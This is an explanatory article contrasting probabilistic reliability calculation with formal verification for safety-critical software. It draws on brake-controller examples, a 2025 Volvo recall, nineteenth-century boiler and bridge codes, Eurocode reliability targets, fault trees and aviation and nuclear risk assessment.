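# Calculable reliability standards and formal verification for safety-critical software and AI systems

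## What is the difference between calculating reliability and proving correctness?

A safety-critical system, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor, can injure people or damage property or the environment if it malfunctions. Engineers argue that such a system deserves trust in two main ways. Reliability engineering estimates the probability that the system will fail. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system obeys a stated rule for every input and in every state of that model. Design codes for boilers, bridges, reactors and aircraft rest partly on calculated margins and failure probabilities. Software now controls many safety-critical machines, but authorities approve it mainly on evidence of how its makers developed it. Whether software could have a calculable standard depends in part on what a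 calculation and a proof can each establish.

The manufacturer of a computer that controls a car's brakes might make two claims about it. One is that it fails less than once in a hundred million hours. The other is that it never commands the brakes to release while the driver is pressing the pedal.

Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose the program has a mistake that releases the brakes if the driver presses the pedal in the same hundredth of a second that a wheel sensor resets, and this happens about once in a billion hours. If nothing else goes wrong, the controller easily meets the failure-rate claim, but the claim that such a release never happens is false. Now suppose the program doesn't have that mistake, but the circuit board overheats and shuts down every few weeks. The failure-rate claim is then far from true, but the claim about release still holds because a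 dead controller commands nothing.

The two claims also need different evidence. To support the failure rate, the manufacturer can run many controllers and count failures, or combine the known failure rates of the parts. *Safety-Critical Systems*, a Gresham College lecture (Thomas, 2017), gives a rule of thumb by which 99% confidence in a rate of one failure per hundred million hours takes about 460 million hours of running without a failure. The trial conditions have to match those of later use. A single failure would lengthen the trial but not refute the claim.

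No amount of driving can establish the claim about release, because the next hour may bring a combination of inputs that did not occur in the trial, but one observed release would refute it. Establishing the claim requires a specification, which states exactly what the system must or must not do, and an argument that covers every possible combination of inputs and internal states. In practice, that argument is usually a proof about a mathematical model of the program.

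Littlewood (1996), in *Evaluation of Software Dependability*, wrote that he might believe a claim that a program has a failure rate of zero. He would not believe a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the target that aviation sets for catastrophic failures, even though zero is the stronger claim. Someone who claims zero is arguing logically that the program is so simple that its makers have examined all of it and found no mistakes. Someone who claims one in a billion hours admits that there may be mistakes but asserts that they will very rarely cause a failure, which is a statement about probability that no feasible trial could support. Littlewood's willingness to accept the logical argument extends only to very simple systems with very simple requirements, and even there the specification may be incomplete or the proof wrong. The argument also does not rule out hardware failures.

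### Failure rate and probability of failure on demand

The failure rate, for which engineers write λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. If the rate stays constant, the chance that a system has failed by time t is

P(failure by time t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The term exp(−λt) is the probability of surviving until time t. Surviving a long period means surviving each of many short intervals in turn, so this probability is the product of many identical factors, each slightly below one, and it decays exponentially. With λ = 0.00001 per hour and 1,000 hours of use, λt is 0.01 and the probability of failure, 1 − exp(−λt), is 0.00995, or about 1%.

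The probability of failure is close to λt when λt is small, but the approximation becomes inaccurate as λt grows. *Exponential*, a page in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with a failure rate of 0.01 per hour, so the mean time to fail, 1/λ, is 100 hours. At 100 hours, λt is 1 but the probability of failure is 0.6321, which means about 63% of such units fail before they reach the average life.

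A rate of one failure in a hundred million hours corresponds to a mean time to failure of more than 11,000 years. The figure is informative only for fleets, because no car is expected to last that long. If a million cars carry the controller and each runs for 400 hours a year, that rate produces four failures a year.

The formula also assumes that the failure rate doesn't change with age. NIST recommends it for the flat middle of the "bathtub curve", which plots failure rate over a product's life. The rate starts high as weak units fail, levels off, and rises again as the remaining units wear out.

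For systems that rarely have to act, engineers use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when it is needed. A reactor's protection system, for example, may sit idle for years before it has to shut the reactor down, so a failure rate per hour gives an operator little information about whether it will work then. The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, first required a probability below 1 in 10,000 for its software-based protection system. Littlewood recounts that doubts arose about whether anyone could demonstrate that figure, and that a new analysis of the whole plant showed 1 in 1,000 was enough. With one demand a year, 1 in 1,000 would mean an average of one missed shutdown every thousand years.

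### Random failures and design faults

A random failure comes from wear, breakage or the environment, and affects individual parts by chance. A design fault is a mistake in the design that is present in every copy and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur.

A June 2025 recall shows how the second kind behaves in a real braking controller. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), which Volvo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), places the fault in the brake control software of 11,469 hybrid and electric cars. The fault could occur in a mode that slows the car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. After coasting downhill in this mode for at least a minute and a half without touching the brake pedal, a driver could press it and get no brake pressure, with no prior warning. Volvo knew of three accidents, none with injuries.

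Volvo estimated that 100% of those cars had the defect. If the cause had been a batch of weak seals, only some cars would have lost their brakes, and new seals would have fixed them. Here the remedy was new software, because a replacement control module with the same software would have had the same defect, and a spare module running it would have failed on the same hill at the same moment. In its own warning to owners, NHTSA gave the coasting time as a minute and forty seconds and traced the defect to an earlier update meant to repair the rear-view cameras. Three decades earlier, Littlewood had written that an attempt to remove one fault often introduces another, so a repaired program is not certain to be better.

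Hardware can fail from design faults, but for a long time most of its failures were random, and reliability theory developed around those. According to Thomas, safety engineers assumed that good practice would remove design faults from electro-mechanical control systems and left these faults out of their calculations. That omission is hard to defend for software, which does not wear out and fails almost entirely because of mistakes in specifying, designing or writing it.

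### Why a deterministic program fails with a probability

A program given the same inputs in the same internal state always does the same thing. Some engineers conclude that it makes no sense to assign a probability to software failure, because a fault that is certain to cause a failure under given conditions is not random.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program considered by itself is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and that its reliability has no meaning. But a program in a car or an aircraft receives inputs from its environment that vary by chance. If some of those inputs trigger a fault, the failures also occur by chance.

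The two NASA engineers turn this into a small model. Let p be the probability that any one input causes a failure, and let the program process K inputs per hour. The chance of getting through n inputs without a failure is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. In t hours the program processes Kt inputs, so

P(failure by time t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt)

This is the same exponential formula, with Kp in place of λ. A controller that reads its sensors ten times a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour. To fail no more than once in a hundred million hours, it can mishandle at most about one input in 3.6 trillion.

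Two kinds of uncertainty go into p. One is about which inputs will arrive, and the other is about which inputs would cause a failure, which the developers of a complex program do not fully know. Volvo's engineers reduced only the second kind when they reproduced the fault in their own tests on 11 June 2025. From then on they had a good idea of what triggered it, but they were as uncertain as before about when any particular driver would next coast down a long hill.

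A program therefore has no single failure rate. A driver in Florida might never coast downhill for ninety seconds, while a driver in the mountains of Colorado might do it every morning, so the second driver faces a far higher failure rate with identical software. Littlewood argues more generally that one cannot infer a program's reliability in one environment from its record in another. The Volvo fault also fits the model poorly, because it depended on a minute and a half of history rather than any single input, and the model treats each input as an independent draw with the same p. Butler and Finelli respond to such complications by arguing that measurement is already infeasible when p is constant, and that a p that changes over time makes it even harder.

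### Reliability and safety

Reliability is how dependably a system performs its function, while safety concerns harm. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) defines risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, a definition under which no system is perfectly safe.

A car that often fails to start is unreliable, but it is safe while parked. Designers use this difference between reliability and safety wherever a system has a harmless state to fall back on. For example, a railway signalling system that turns every signal red when a part fails will delay many trains but injure nobody. An aircraft in flight has no such state, so its safety depends much more on reliability.

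A reliable system can still be dangerous. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, the software safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and a crowded shopping mall but is safe to fire only in the desert. She also described a chemical plant that makes its product without interruption while polluting the land around it. A requirement can miss such dangers too. Littlewood noticed that the planned US air traffic control system of the 1990s was limited to three seconds of downtime a year but apparently had no limit on the rate of safety-related events. A system could meet the downtime limit while showing an aircraft in the wrong place.

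The braking claims differ in the same way. A failure rate usually counts a harmless shutdown and a loss of braking alike unless someone specifies which failures matter, while the claim about release concerns one dangerous act. Littlewood suggested using both methods on one system, proving that certain dangerous events cannot happen and assessing the rest of its reliability with probability. He thought that at Sizewell B, a simple backup free of design faults could have backed up the complicated software for every demand. The backup that the designers chose early in the project covered most demands but not all.

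### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its specification, while validation shows that the specification, and the system built to it, serve the real need. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the requirements, and validation to the intended purpose in the intended environment. Engineers can do either by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Formal verification uses proof to show that a system meets its specification.

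The claim about the brakes, that the controller shall never command release while the driver is pressing the pedal, seems sound as a specification but would forbid anti-lock braking. An anti-lock system repeatedly releases the pressure for a fraction of a second while the driver is pressing hard, because a locked wheel cannot steer. A team could correctly prove that its program obeys the rule and still deliver a car that slides straight on across ice. The rule also allows a controller that fails to build up pressure, as in the Volvo recall, because such a controller need never command a release. And the program detects the driver's foot only through a signal from a pedal sensor, so a proof about the signal doesn't help when the sensor breaks.

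Leveson goes much further, arguing in Communications of the ACM that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models agree with each other. Her example is the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance software, which was safe on that rocket but led to the loss of an Ariane 5 when engineers reused it. Her evidence, the hundreds of accident reports she has examined, deserves weight, but her claim is hard for others to test. She attributes flaws that others blame on the program's logic to inadequate requirements, and if "requirements" is defined that broadly, few coding mistakes could count against her claim. In its filing, Volvo blames a faulty software modification, which could mean that programmers implemented a good requirement incorrectly or followed a bad one. In either case, a proof is worth no more than the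 specification it starts from.

Unlike written code, a learned component, usually a neural network, follows a rule that no one wrote down. Its developers fitted its behaviour to data, such as thousands of street scenes with the pedestrians marked. Other components have a written functional specification, but a learned component's specification is, as the National Academies put it, its set of training examples. Those examples do not specify what the component must do with a scene that is not among them.

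## How did boilers and bridges come to be designed by calculation?

Steam boilers and iron bridges were in everyday use before anyone could calculate reliably when they would fail. Engineers sized them largely by experience, and inquiries after explosions and collapses revealed what the designers had not known or had not checked. The resulting design codes at first used only safety margins, and some added failure probabilities in the second half of the twentieth century.

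### Explosions and the first experiments

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and seldom exploded. James Watt opposed higher pressures as too dangerous, but his patent expired in 1800, and Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States soon built high-pressure engines. Many of the new owners did not understand their equipment, and attendants sometimes put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives two recorded explosions and three deaths for the first decade of the century, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths for the 1860s. The early counts are almost certainly too low, and Britain had far more boilers by the 1860s, but from about 1840 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the country's stationary engines.

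In the United States the worst boiler explosions happened on steamboats. The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Engineers disagreed about the cause. Some thought water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. Others thought cold water flashed into steam at enormous pressure when it met hot metal. In 1830 the Treasury gave the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, about $1,500 to find the cause. Historians regard this as the first federal grant for scientific research.

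Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes the experiments. One team built a small boiler with glass walls and a larger one of iron. When they injected water into hot steam, the pressure fell, and more water made it fall further. In a quarry outside the city, they slowly raised the pressure in test boilers until the boilers burst, which refuted the steamboat men's belief that only a sudden surge could burst a boiler. A second team, under Walter Johnson, built a machine to measure the strength of iron and copper at high temperatures.

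Johnson's measurements mattered for design because they gave engineers a strength to compare with the stress in the boiler. Steam at pressure p pushes the two halves of a cylindrical boiler apart. On each inch of its length the force is p times the diameter D, and two thicknesses t of plate resist it, so

stress in the plate = pD / 2t

The boiler bursts when this stress exceeds the strength of the metal or, more often, of a seam. In England the engineer William Fairbairn began testing seams in 1838 and published the results in 1850 in *An Experimental Inquiry into the Strength of Wrought-Iron Plates*. Engineers took from his work the rule that a seam with a single row of rivets is about 56% as strong as the solid plate.

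### From an inspector's opinion to a pressure limit

The U.S. Congress had the Franklin Institute's reports by 1837 but acted only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. That July it passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required every steamboat's boilers to be inspected at least once every six months. Inspectors had to say whether the boilers were "sound and fit for use", but the act gave them no technical criterion for deciding. An explosion also counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

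In 1852 the U.S. Congress added a numerical limit on boiler pressure. It allowed a new high-pressure boiler 42 inches in diameter, made of good iron plate a quarter of an inch thick, to work at no more than 110 psi, and told inspectors to rate other boilers by their strength compared with this one. At 110 psi, the formula above gives a stress of 110 × 42 / 0.5 = 9,240 psi in the standard boiler's plate. A 48-inch boiler of the same plate reaches that stress at about 96 psi.

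Every year inspectors also had to fill each high-pressure boiler with water and pump it to one and a half times its working pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test splits or leaks much less violently than in a steam explosion. The new law also required a boiler water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving. On many boats the pumps that fed the boilers ran off the main shaft and stopped when the boat did, so at landings the water level dropped and the fire heated bare metal. To deal with this hazard, Congress had told crews in 1838 to open the safety valve during stops.

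Contemporaries disagreed about the law's results. A supporter claimed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the law's first seven months. The magazine complained in *Steamboat Accidents* that many accidents had happened across the country since the law took effect. Much later, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) provided a better measure by combining explosion records for the western rivers with estimates of how far the boats had carried people. Its rates imply 16 explosions and 238 deaths there in 1852, and 5 explosions and 10 deaths in 1853.

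One year is weak evidence, but explosions were also rarer over the longer period after the 1852 law. The yearly rate averaged about 9 explosions per billion person-miles from 1839 to 1852 and about 2 from 1853 to 1860. It had been falling since long before the law, from an average of about 44 in the late 1820s, as builders and crews gained experience. Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend and still found a clear effect of the 1852 law, but none of the 1838 law. Their estimate, which comes from a first draft, probably overstates the 1852 law's effect, because independent feed pumps, which kept water flowing while a boat was stopped, spread in the years just before it. A before-and-after statistical comparison cannot easily separate the effect of the pumps from that of the law.

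### Inspection, insurance and the boiler code

Britain relied on voluntary inspection for much longer. When a boiler explosion killed someone, a coroner's jury with no engineering knowledge almost always returned a verdict of accidental death, and nobody learned the cause. In 1855 Fairbairn and 271 steam users in Manchester set up an association whose inspectors examined members' boilers and advised on repairs. He wanted to prevent explosions and to remove any pretext for government inspection. At first the association paid nothing if an inspected boiler burst, so rival companies began to sell inspection together with insurance. This gave the inspector's employer a financial stake in preventing explosions.

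These bodies had good safety records but reached few boilers. Bartrip cites an estimate that fewer than 20,000 of the at least 100,000 boilers in use in 1870 were under independent inspection. The firms that paid for inspection were probably the careful ones, and an insurer that found a dangerous boiler could only refuse to renew the policy. A parliamentary committee nevertheless rejected compulsory inspection in 1871, arguing that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Its chairman sat on the committee of the Manchester association, which stood to lose business to government inspectors.

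The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 gave the Board of Trade power to investigate explosions, including those that killed nobody, but still did not require boilers to be inspected. Deaths had already begun to fall, from about 71 a year in the 1860s to about 29 a year in 1883–85. Bartrip lists several possible reasons, including mild steel (which is stronger than wrought iron), better riveting, private inspection and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. He does not claim to know how much each contributed. Parliament did not make regular examination of factory boilers compulsory until 1901.

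American law did less for boilers on land, because the act of 1852 covered only steamboats. In an essay comparing boilers with software (IEEE *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021), Leveson reports that boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain in 1905 and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. She credits Britain's enforced standards, but they can explain only part of the gap, since most of the British decline came before inspection was compulsory.

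Private insurers had begun inspecting American boilers decades earlier. *Learning from Ignorance* (Thomson, 2013) dates this to just after the explosion of the steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, which killed more than 1,500 people. Days before the explosion, repairers had cut out a bulging section of one boiler and riveted on a thinner plate. A patch half as thick reaches its breaking stress at half the pressure, according to the stress formula. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured only boilers it had inspected.

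But inspection could miss a defect. On 20 March 1905, an old boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, where it was a spare in use during maintenance of a newer one. The explosion and fire killed 58 people. An inspector had examined the boiler the previous December, and investigators blamed a hidden defect. After another shoe factory explosion in the state in 1906, a five-man Board of Boiler Rules drew up requirements that Massachusetts enacted. Thomson calls them the most rigid in the country then.

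A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states now faced the prospect of a different set of rules in each. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) formed a committee in 1911 to write a uniform code, and published the first edition in 1915. It included this formula for the allowable working pressure:

P = S × t × E / (R × F)

S is the strength of the plate, t is its thickness, E is the strength of the seam as a fraction of the plate's, R is the radius of the boiler, and F is a safety factor, which the committee set at 5 for new boilers. If the standard boiler of 1852 had iron that broke at 50,000 psi and a seam with a single row of rivets, it would burst at about 333 psi, roughly three times the 110 psi that Congress allowed. The ASME formula would have limited it to 67 psi.

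The formula does not account for cracks, and the code dealt with those partly through construction rules. For example, cracks could grow unseen in a "lap" seam, where the edges of two plates overlapped, so the committee forbade such seams along the length of larger boilers. States and Canadian provinces later wrote the code into law. According to Thomson, the rate of boiler explosions in the United States had fallen to practically zero by about 1970, although typical pressures in power stations had risen from at most 150 psi in the nineteenth century to around 2,400 psi. Better steel, welding and crack detection contributed to this fall along with the code.

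### Three bridge collapses

Bridge designers had formulas for the strength of a beam by the 1840s, but these were of little use if they left out a load or a way the beam could fail. Robert Stephenson's railway bridge over the River Dee at Chester rested on cast-iron girders, each made of three castings bolted end to end. Wrought-iron bars along the sides were supposed to share the load. In May 1847, shortly after workmen added ballast to the track, a girder broke under a train and five people died.

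The bars had helped much less than Stephenson assumed. Engineers also knew little about how repeated loading by trains affects iron. A royal commission tested this and reported in 1849 that iron bars could hardly bear repeated loading at one third of their breaking weight without injury. It advised making beams strong enough to bear six times the greatest load they would carry.

The Tay Bridge in Scotland failed in high wind, for which its designer, Thomas Bouch, had made no special allowance. On 28 December 1879 a gale blew down its highest spans while a train was crossing, killing everyone on board. Historians have confirmed 59 victims, fewer than the early estimates of about 75. A government inspector had tested the bridge with heavy locomotives before it opened, but their weight pressed downwards, so the test showed almost nothing about the bridge's resistance to sideways force. The court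 of inquiry also found defective iron castings and loose bracing that maintenance had not fixed. The Board of Trade afterwards required railway bridges to withstand a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot.

The main failure at Quebec was in checking. The designers of a cantilever bridge over the St Lawrence lengthened its main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet but kept using weights estimated for the shorter span. By the time they noticed, workers had made much of the steel, and the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, accepted the higher stresses. He had also resisted a proposal for government engineers to review his specifications.

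Engineers also lacked knowledge at Quebec. The bridge's large compression members were steel plates held together by light lattice bars, and nobody had tested members of that size. In August 1907 workers saw some of them bending. Cooper telegraphed the contractor to add no more load, but the warning did not reach the site in time. The bridge fell on 29 August and killed 75 of the 86 workers on it.

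### From the safety factor to the reliability index

A safety factor is the load that would break a part divided by the load its designer allows on it. The commission's factor of six and ASME's factor of five each had to cover weak material, unexpectedly heavy loads and errors in the theory. Both values came from judgement and experience. ASME later lowered its factor to four and then, in 1999, to 3.5 as materials and inspection improved.

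An engineer cannot work out how likely failure is from the safety factor alone. Suppose one type of beam has a mean strength of 500 kilonewtons (kN), and the greatest load on each beam during its life averages 300 kN. The safety factor, mean strength divided by mean load, is 1.67. Almost no beam will fail if strength and load hardly vary, but if both vary widely, a weak beam will fairly often have to carry a heavy load, even though the factor is still 1.67.

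Alfred Freudenthal argued in the 1940s that engineers should treat strength and load as random quantities, and C. Allin Cornell proposed a simple way of doing this for building codes in 1969. Subtract the load from the strength to get the margin. The beam fails if the margin is negative. When strength and load vary independently, the mean margin is the difference between their means, and its variance is the sum of their variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations by which the mean margin exceeds zero:

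β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(variance of strength + variance of load)

If the standard deviation is 50 kN for strength and 30 kN for load, the variances are 2,500 and 900. The denominator is √3,400, or about 58.3 kN, so β is 200 / 58.3, or about 3.4. If strength and load both follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability that the margin is negative is about 3 in 10,000. Doubling both standard deviations halves β to 1.7 and raises that probability to about 4 in 100, but it doesn't change the safety factor.

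The probability of failure depends heavily on the extreme ends of the curves, where engineers have the fewest measurements. If strength and load instead follow the lognormal distribution, which rules out negative values, the same means and standard deviations give a probability of about 1.5 in 10,000. A few hundred tests on beams would seldom show which curve is right. The calculation also covers only one way that one part can fail, so a system with many parts needs further methods, such as fault trees.

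### The Eurocode targets and partial factors

The Eurocodes are the European standards for structural design. European standards bodies adopted EN 1990 in 2002 as the basis for the other Eurocodes. It recommends a minimum β that rises with the consequences of collapse. The probabilities below are calculated from each β using the normal distribution.

| Consequences of collapse | Example | Minimum β, one year | Minimum β, 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years |
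|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouse | 4.2 | 3.3 | 5 in 10,000 |
| Medium | Home or office | 4.7 | 3.8 | 7 in 100,000 |
| High | Grandstand or concert hall | 5.2 | 4.3 | 9 in 1,000,000 |

The one-year β is higher because a structure is less likely to face an extreme load in one year than in 50. If the example beam's load is the greatest in 50 years, its β of 3.4 is enough for a greenhouse but not for an office.

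Few designers compute β themselves. They use partial factors, which are separate margins on strength and load set by code writers. A standard method multiplies the required β by 0.8 for strength and by 0.7 for load. For the office target of 3.8, the beam's design strength is 500 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 50 = 348 kN and its design load is 300 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 30 = 380 kN. The beam fails the check because its design load exceeds its design strength.

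The designer doesn't need to see these standard deviations. The code can specify a "characteristic" strength, which 95% of beams exceed (about 418 kN here). It can then require the designer to divide that strength by 1.20 and multiply the mean load by 1.27, which gives the same 348 and 380 kN. A stronger beam, with a mean of 550 kN and the same 10% variation, passes the check, and its β is 4.0, slightly above the target. In practice, EN 1990 recommends multiplying permanent loads, such as the weight of the floors, by 1.35 and variable loads, such as people and snow, by 1.5 in the basic check. Other Eurocodes set the factors for each material.

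### Calculated and observed failures

The main objection to these probabilities is that most real collapses have causes that the calculation leaves out. In 1976 Miroslav Matousek and Jörg Schneider of ETH Zurich examined 800 cases of structural failure and damage and attributed most of them to human error. Assuming a larger variance would not solve the problem. At the Quebec Bridge, for example, an allowance for steel plates slightly heavier than specified would not have covered the error of using a weight estimated for a shorter bridge.

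Observed failure rates can be much higher than the targets. In *Bridge Failure Rates, Consequences, and Predictive Trends*, a 2014 dissertation at Utah State University, Wesley Cook estimated that about one in 4,700 bridges in the United States collapses each year. That is about 160 times the one-year probability implied by the Eurocode target for medium consequences (β = 4.7). The comparison is rough because those bridges follow American codes, many are old, and floods that wash away the soil under the foundations cause a large share of the collapses. Even so, it shows that the target β is not a forecast of how often bridges collapse.

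Defenders of the method largely accept this. EN 1990 describes the probabilities as notional, meaning that they are used to set the factors and compare designs and need not match actual failure rates. If two roofs face the same snow and their designers make the same assumptions about its weight, the roof with a β of 4.3 has a better margin against snow than the one with 3.3, however likely it is that somebody misreads a drawing. An engineer can also see whether extra steel would improve reliability more in a beam or in a column. EN 1990 deals with human error separately, through supervision and inspection, and recommends that an independent organisation check the design where a collapse would have the most serious consequences.

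This reply is convincing for familiar structures. Code writers set most of the Eurocode's partial factors by calibrating them against long building practice, so that new structures would be about as safe as older ones that had performed well. That experience also covers, to some extent, mistakes and effects that the formula leaves out. A new kind of structure, such as the Quebec Bridge, has no such record. The bridge was to have the longest cantilever span in the world.

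## How is the failure probability of an aircraft or a nuclear plant calculated?

An airliner or a reactor has many thousands of parts, and designers try to make its worst failures too rare to measure by waiting for them. But parts such as pumps, valves and relays fail often enough for their owners to count the failures. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of a rare system failure from the parts' failure records and a diagram of how the system depends on those parts.

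### Fault trees

The usual diagram is a fault tree. An analyst puts an unwanted event, called the top event, at the top and works downwards by asking what could cause it. A gate connects each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, while an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. The analyst stops at events that have failure data, such as a pump failing to start, which are called basic events.

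For example, an emergency cooling system might have two pumps that draw water through a single valve, with either pump able to supply enough water alone. The top event in its fault tree is that no water arrives when the reactor needs it. An OR gate connects this event to two possible causes, which are that the valve sticks shut or that both pumps fail. The second cause is the output of an AND gate that joins the failures of pump A and pump B.

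Suppose each pump fails once in 1,000 demands and the valve once in 100,000. If the pumps fail independently, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at the AND gate:

P(both pumps fail) = 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

At the OR gate the analyst adds, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small:

P(no water) = 0.00001 + 0.000001 = 0.000011

The system fails about once in 91,000 demands. The valve accounts for ten-elevenths of the failure probability, so adding a second valve alongside the first would reduce it far more than adding a third pump.

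A minimal cut set is a smallest group of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two: the valve alone, and the two pumps together. A real tree can have thousands, and software lists them and adds up their probabilities.

Failures that go unnoticed need more care. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for manufacturers who have to comply with section 25.1309 of its rules for large airliners, gives an example. One part fails at a rate of 1 in 10 million hours, so its chance of failing during a 2.5-hour flight is 0.00000025. A second part fails at a rate of 4 in a million hours, but its failure can go unnoticed for up to 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed is as high as 0.004. Multiplying these gives a chance of one in a billion per flight that both parts fail.

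The example has seven cut sets, whose probabilities add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight, or 0.9 in a billion per flight hour. That meets the FAA's target of one in a billion, but the design still doesn't meet all of the FAA's requirements. One reason is that the FAA limits the probability of such a hidden failure to 1 in 1,000, so that an aircraft rarely flies when one more failure would be catastrophic. Checking the second part every 250 hours would just meet this limit.

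### Common-cause failure

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Two pumps of the same make in the same room can fail together because of a flood, a lost power supply or a mechanic who fits the wrong seal to both. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

Suppose 5% of each pump's failures disable both pumps at once. The probability of losing both that way is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The other 95% of failures are independent and add less than 1 in a million. The pair is about 50 times more likely to fail than in the first calculation. A third identical pump would lower the probability of losing every pump to 1 in a billion if all failures were independent, but if the shared causes disable all three, the probability stays near 1 in 20,000.

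The 5% therefore matters more than almost any other number in the tree, and it is one of the hardest to measure. If a plant tested its pumps every month, well over a thousand years would pass, on average, before a test revealed a shared failure, so analysts have to pool records from many plants, whose pumps and maintenance differ, or rely on judgement.

The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. Its rules forbid any design in which a single failure causes a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Manufacturers have to look for shared causes in three ways. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment nearby. They study outside threats, such as fire, bird strikes and burst tyres, that could disable several systems. They also look for mistakes in specification, manufacture or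 maintenance that could affect supposedly independent parts.

### The target of one in a billion flight hours

British authorities worked out aviation's target in the 1960s while setting standards for Concorde. According to the FAA's history, they estimated that serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of them. They reasoned that systems on a new aircraft should cause serious accidents less than once in 10 million hours.

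To check a design directly against that limit, a manufacturer would have to analyse every hazard in every system and add up the results. The authorities found this impractical. They assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning distinct system failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of the risk:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 / 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

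The FAA adopted this approach in 1982. The Joint Aviation Authorities gave the same derivation in *System Design and Analysis*, the European guidance that preceded that of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), and acknowledged that they had assumed the figure of 100 "arbitrarily". The FAA has since aligned its severity classes and probabilities with EASA's. Both agencies allow less severe failures to occur more often, up to about 10⁻⁷ per hour for a hazardous condition, which might kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁵ for a major one, which might injure passengers or noticeably reduce safety margins.

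The target applies to each condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours in total. One condition exactly at the limit would cause 0.09 accidents on average over the life of the fleet, and a hundred would cause nine. Most conditions on a real aircraft should be well below the limit, but an aircraft with more than 100 conditions could exceed the original allowance even if every condition met its target.

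The FAA, which does not present the calculated probability as a forecast, accepts a result up to about three times the target because failure data for components are seldom precise. It considers the probability of errors by pilots and mechanics impossible to quantify at present, so an analyst may assume that they carry out reasonable tasks correctly. Even a result below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

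The FAA defends keeping the 1960s values by pointing to airliners' safety record in service. That record is good evidence for the whole method, which also includes backup systems, the ban on catastrophic single failures and engineering judgement, but it can't show how much of the safety came from the values themselves.

### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Nuclear engineers used fault trees to estimate the risk from a whole plant. In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, who proposed adding up the probabilities of countless chains of component failures. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Stephen Hanauer, a senior adviser at the commission, was persuaded but wondered whether they dared to start "till we really know how". Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had differed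 wildly.

The result was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, shortly after taking over reactor regulation. The study was the first full probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

A probabilistic risk assessment begins with an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and follows an event tree, which branches according to whether each safety system works. Fault trees give the probability of each branch. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of reactor operation and both cooling pumps then fail once in 20,000 demands, that sequence happens once in 20 million reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in damaged fuel gives the core-damage frequency. WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

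Critics attacked the study's incomplete data, its calculations and its comparisons of reactor accidents with other risks. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues praised the method but could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low. According to an NRC summary, they believed the study had in general greatly understated the error bounds, the range within which the true values probably lay. They also found that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms.

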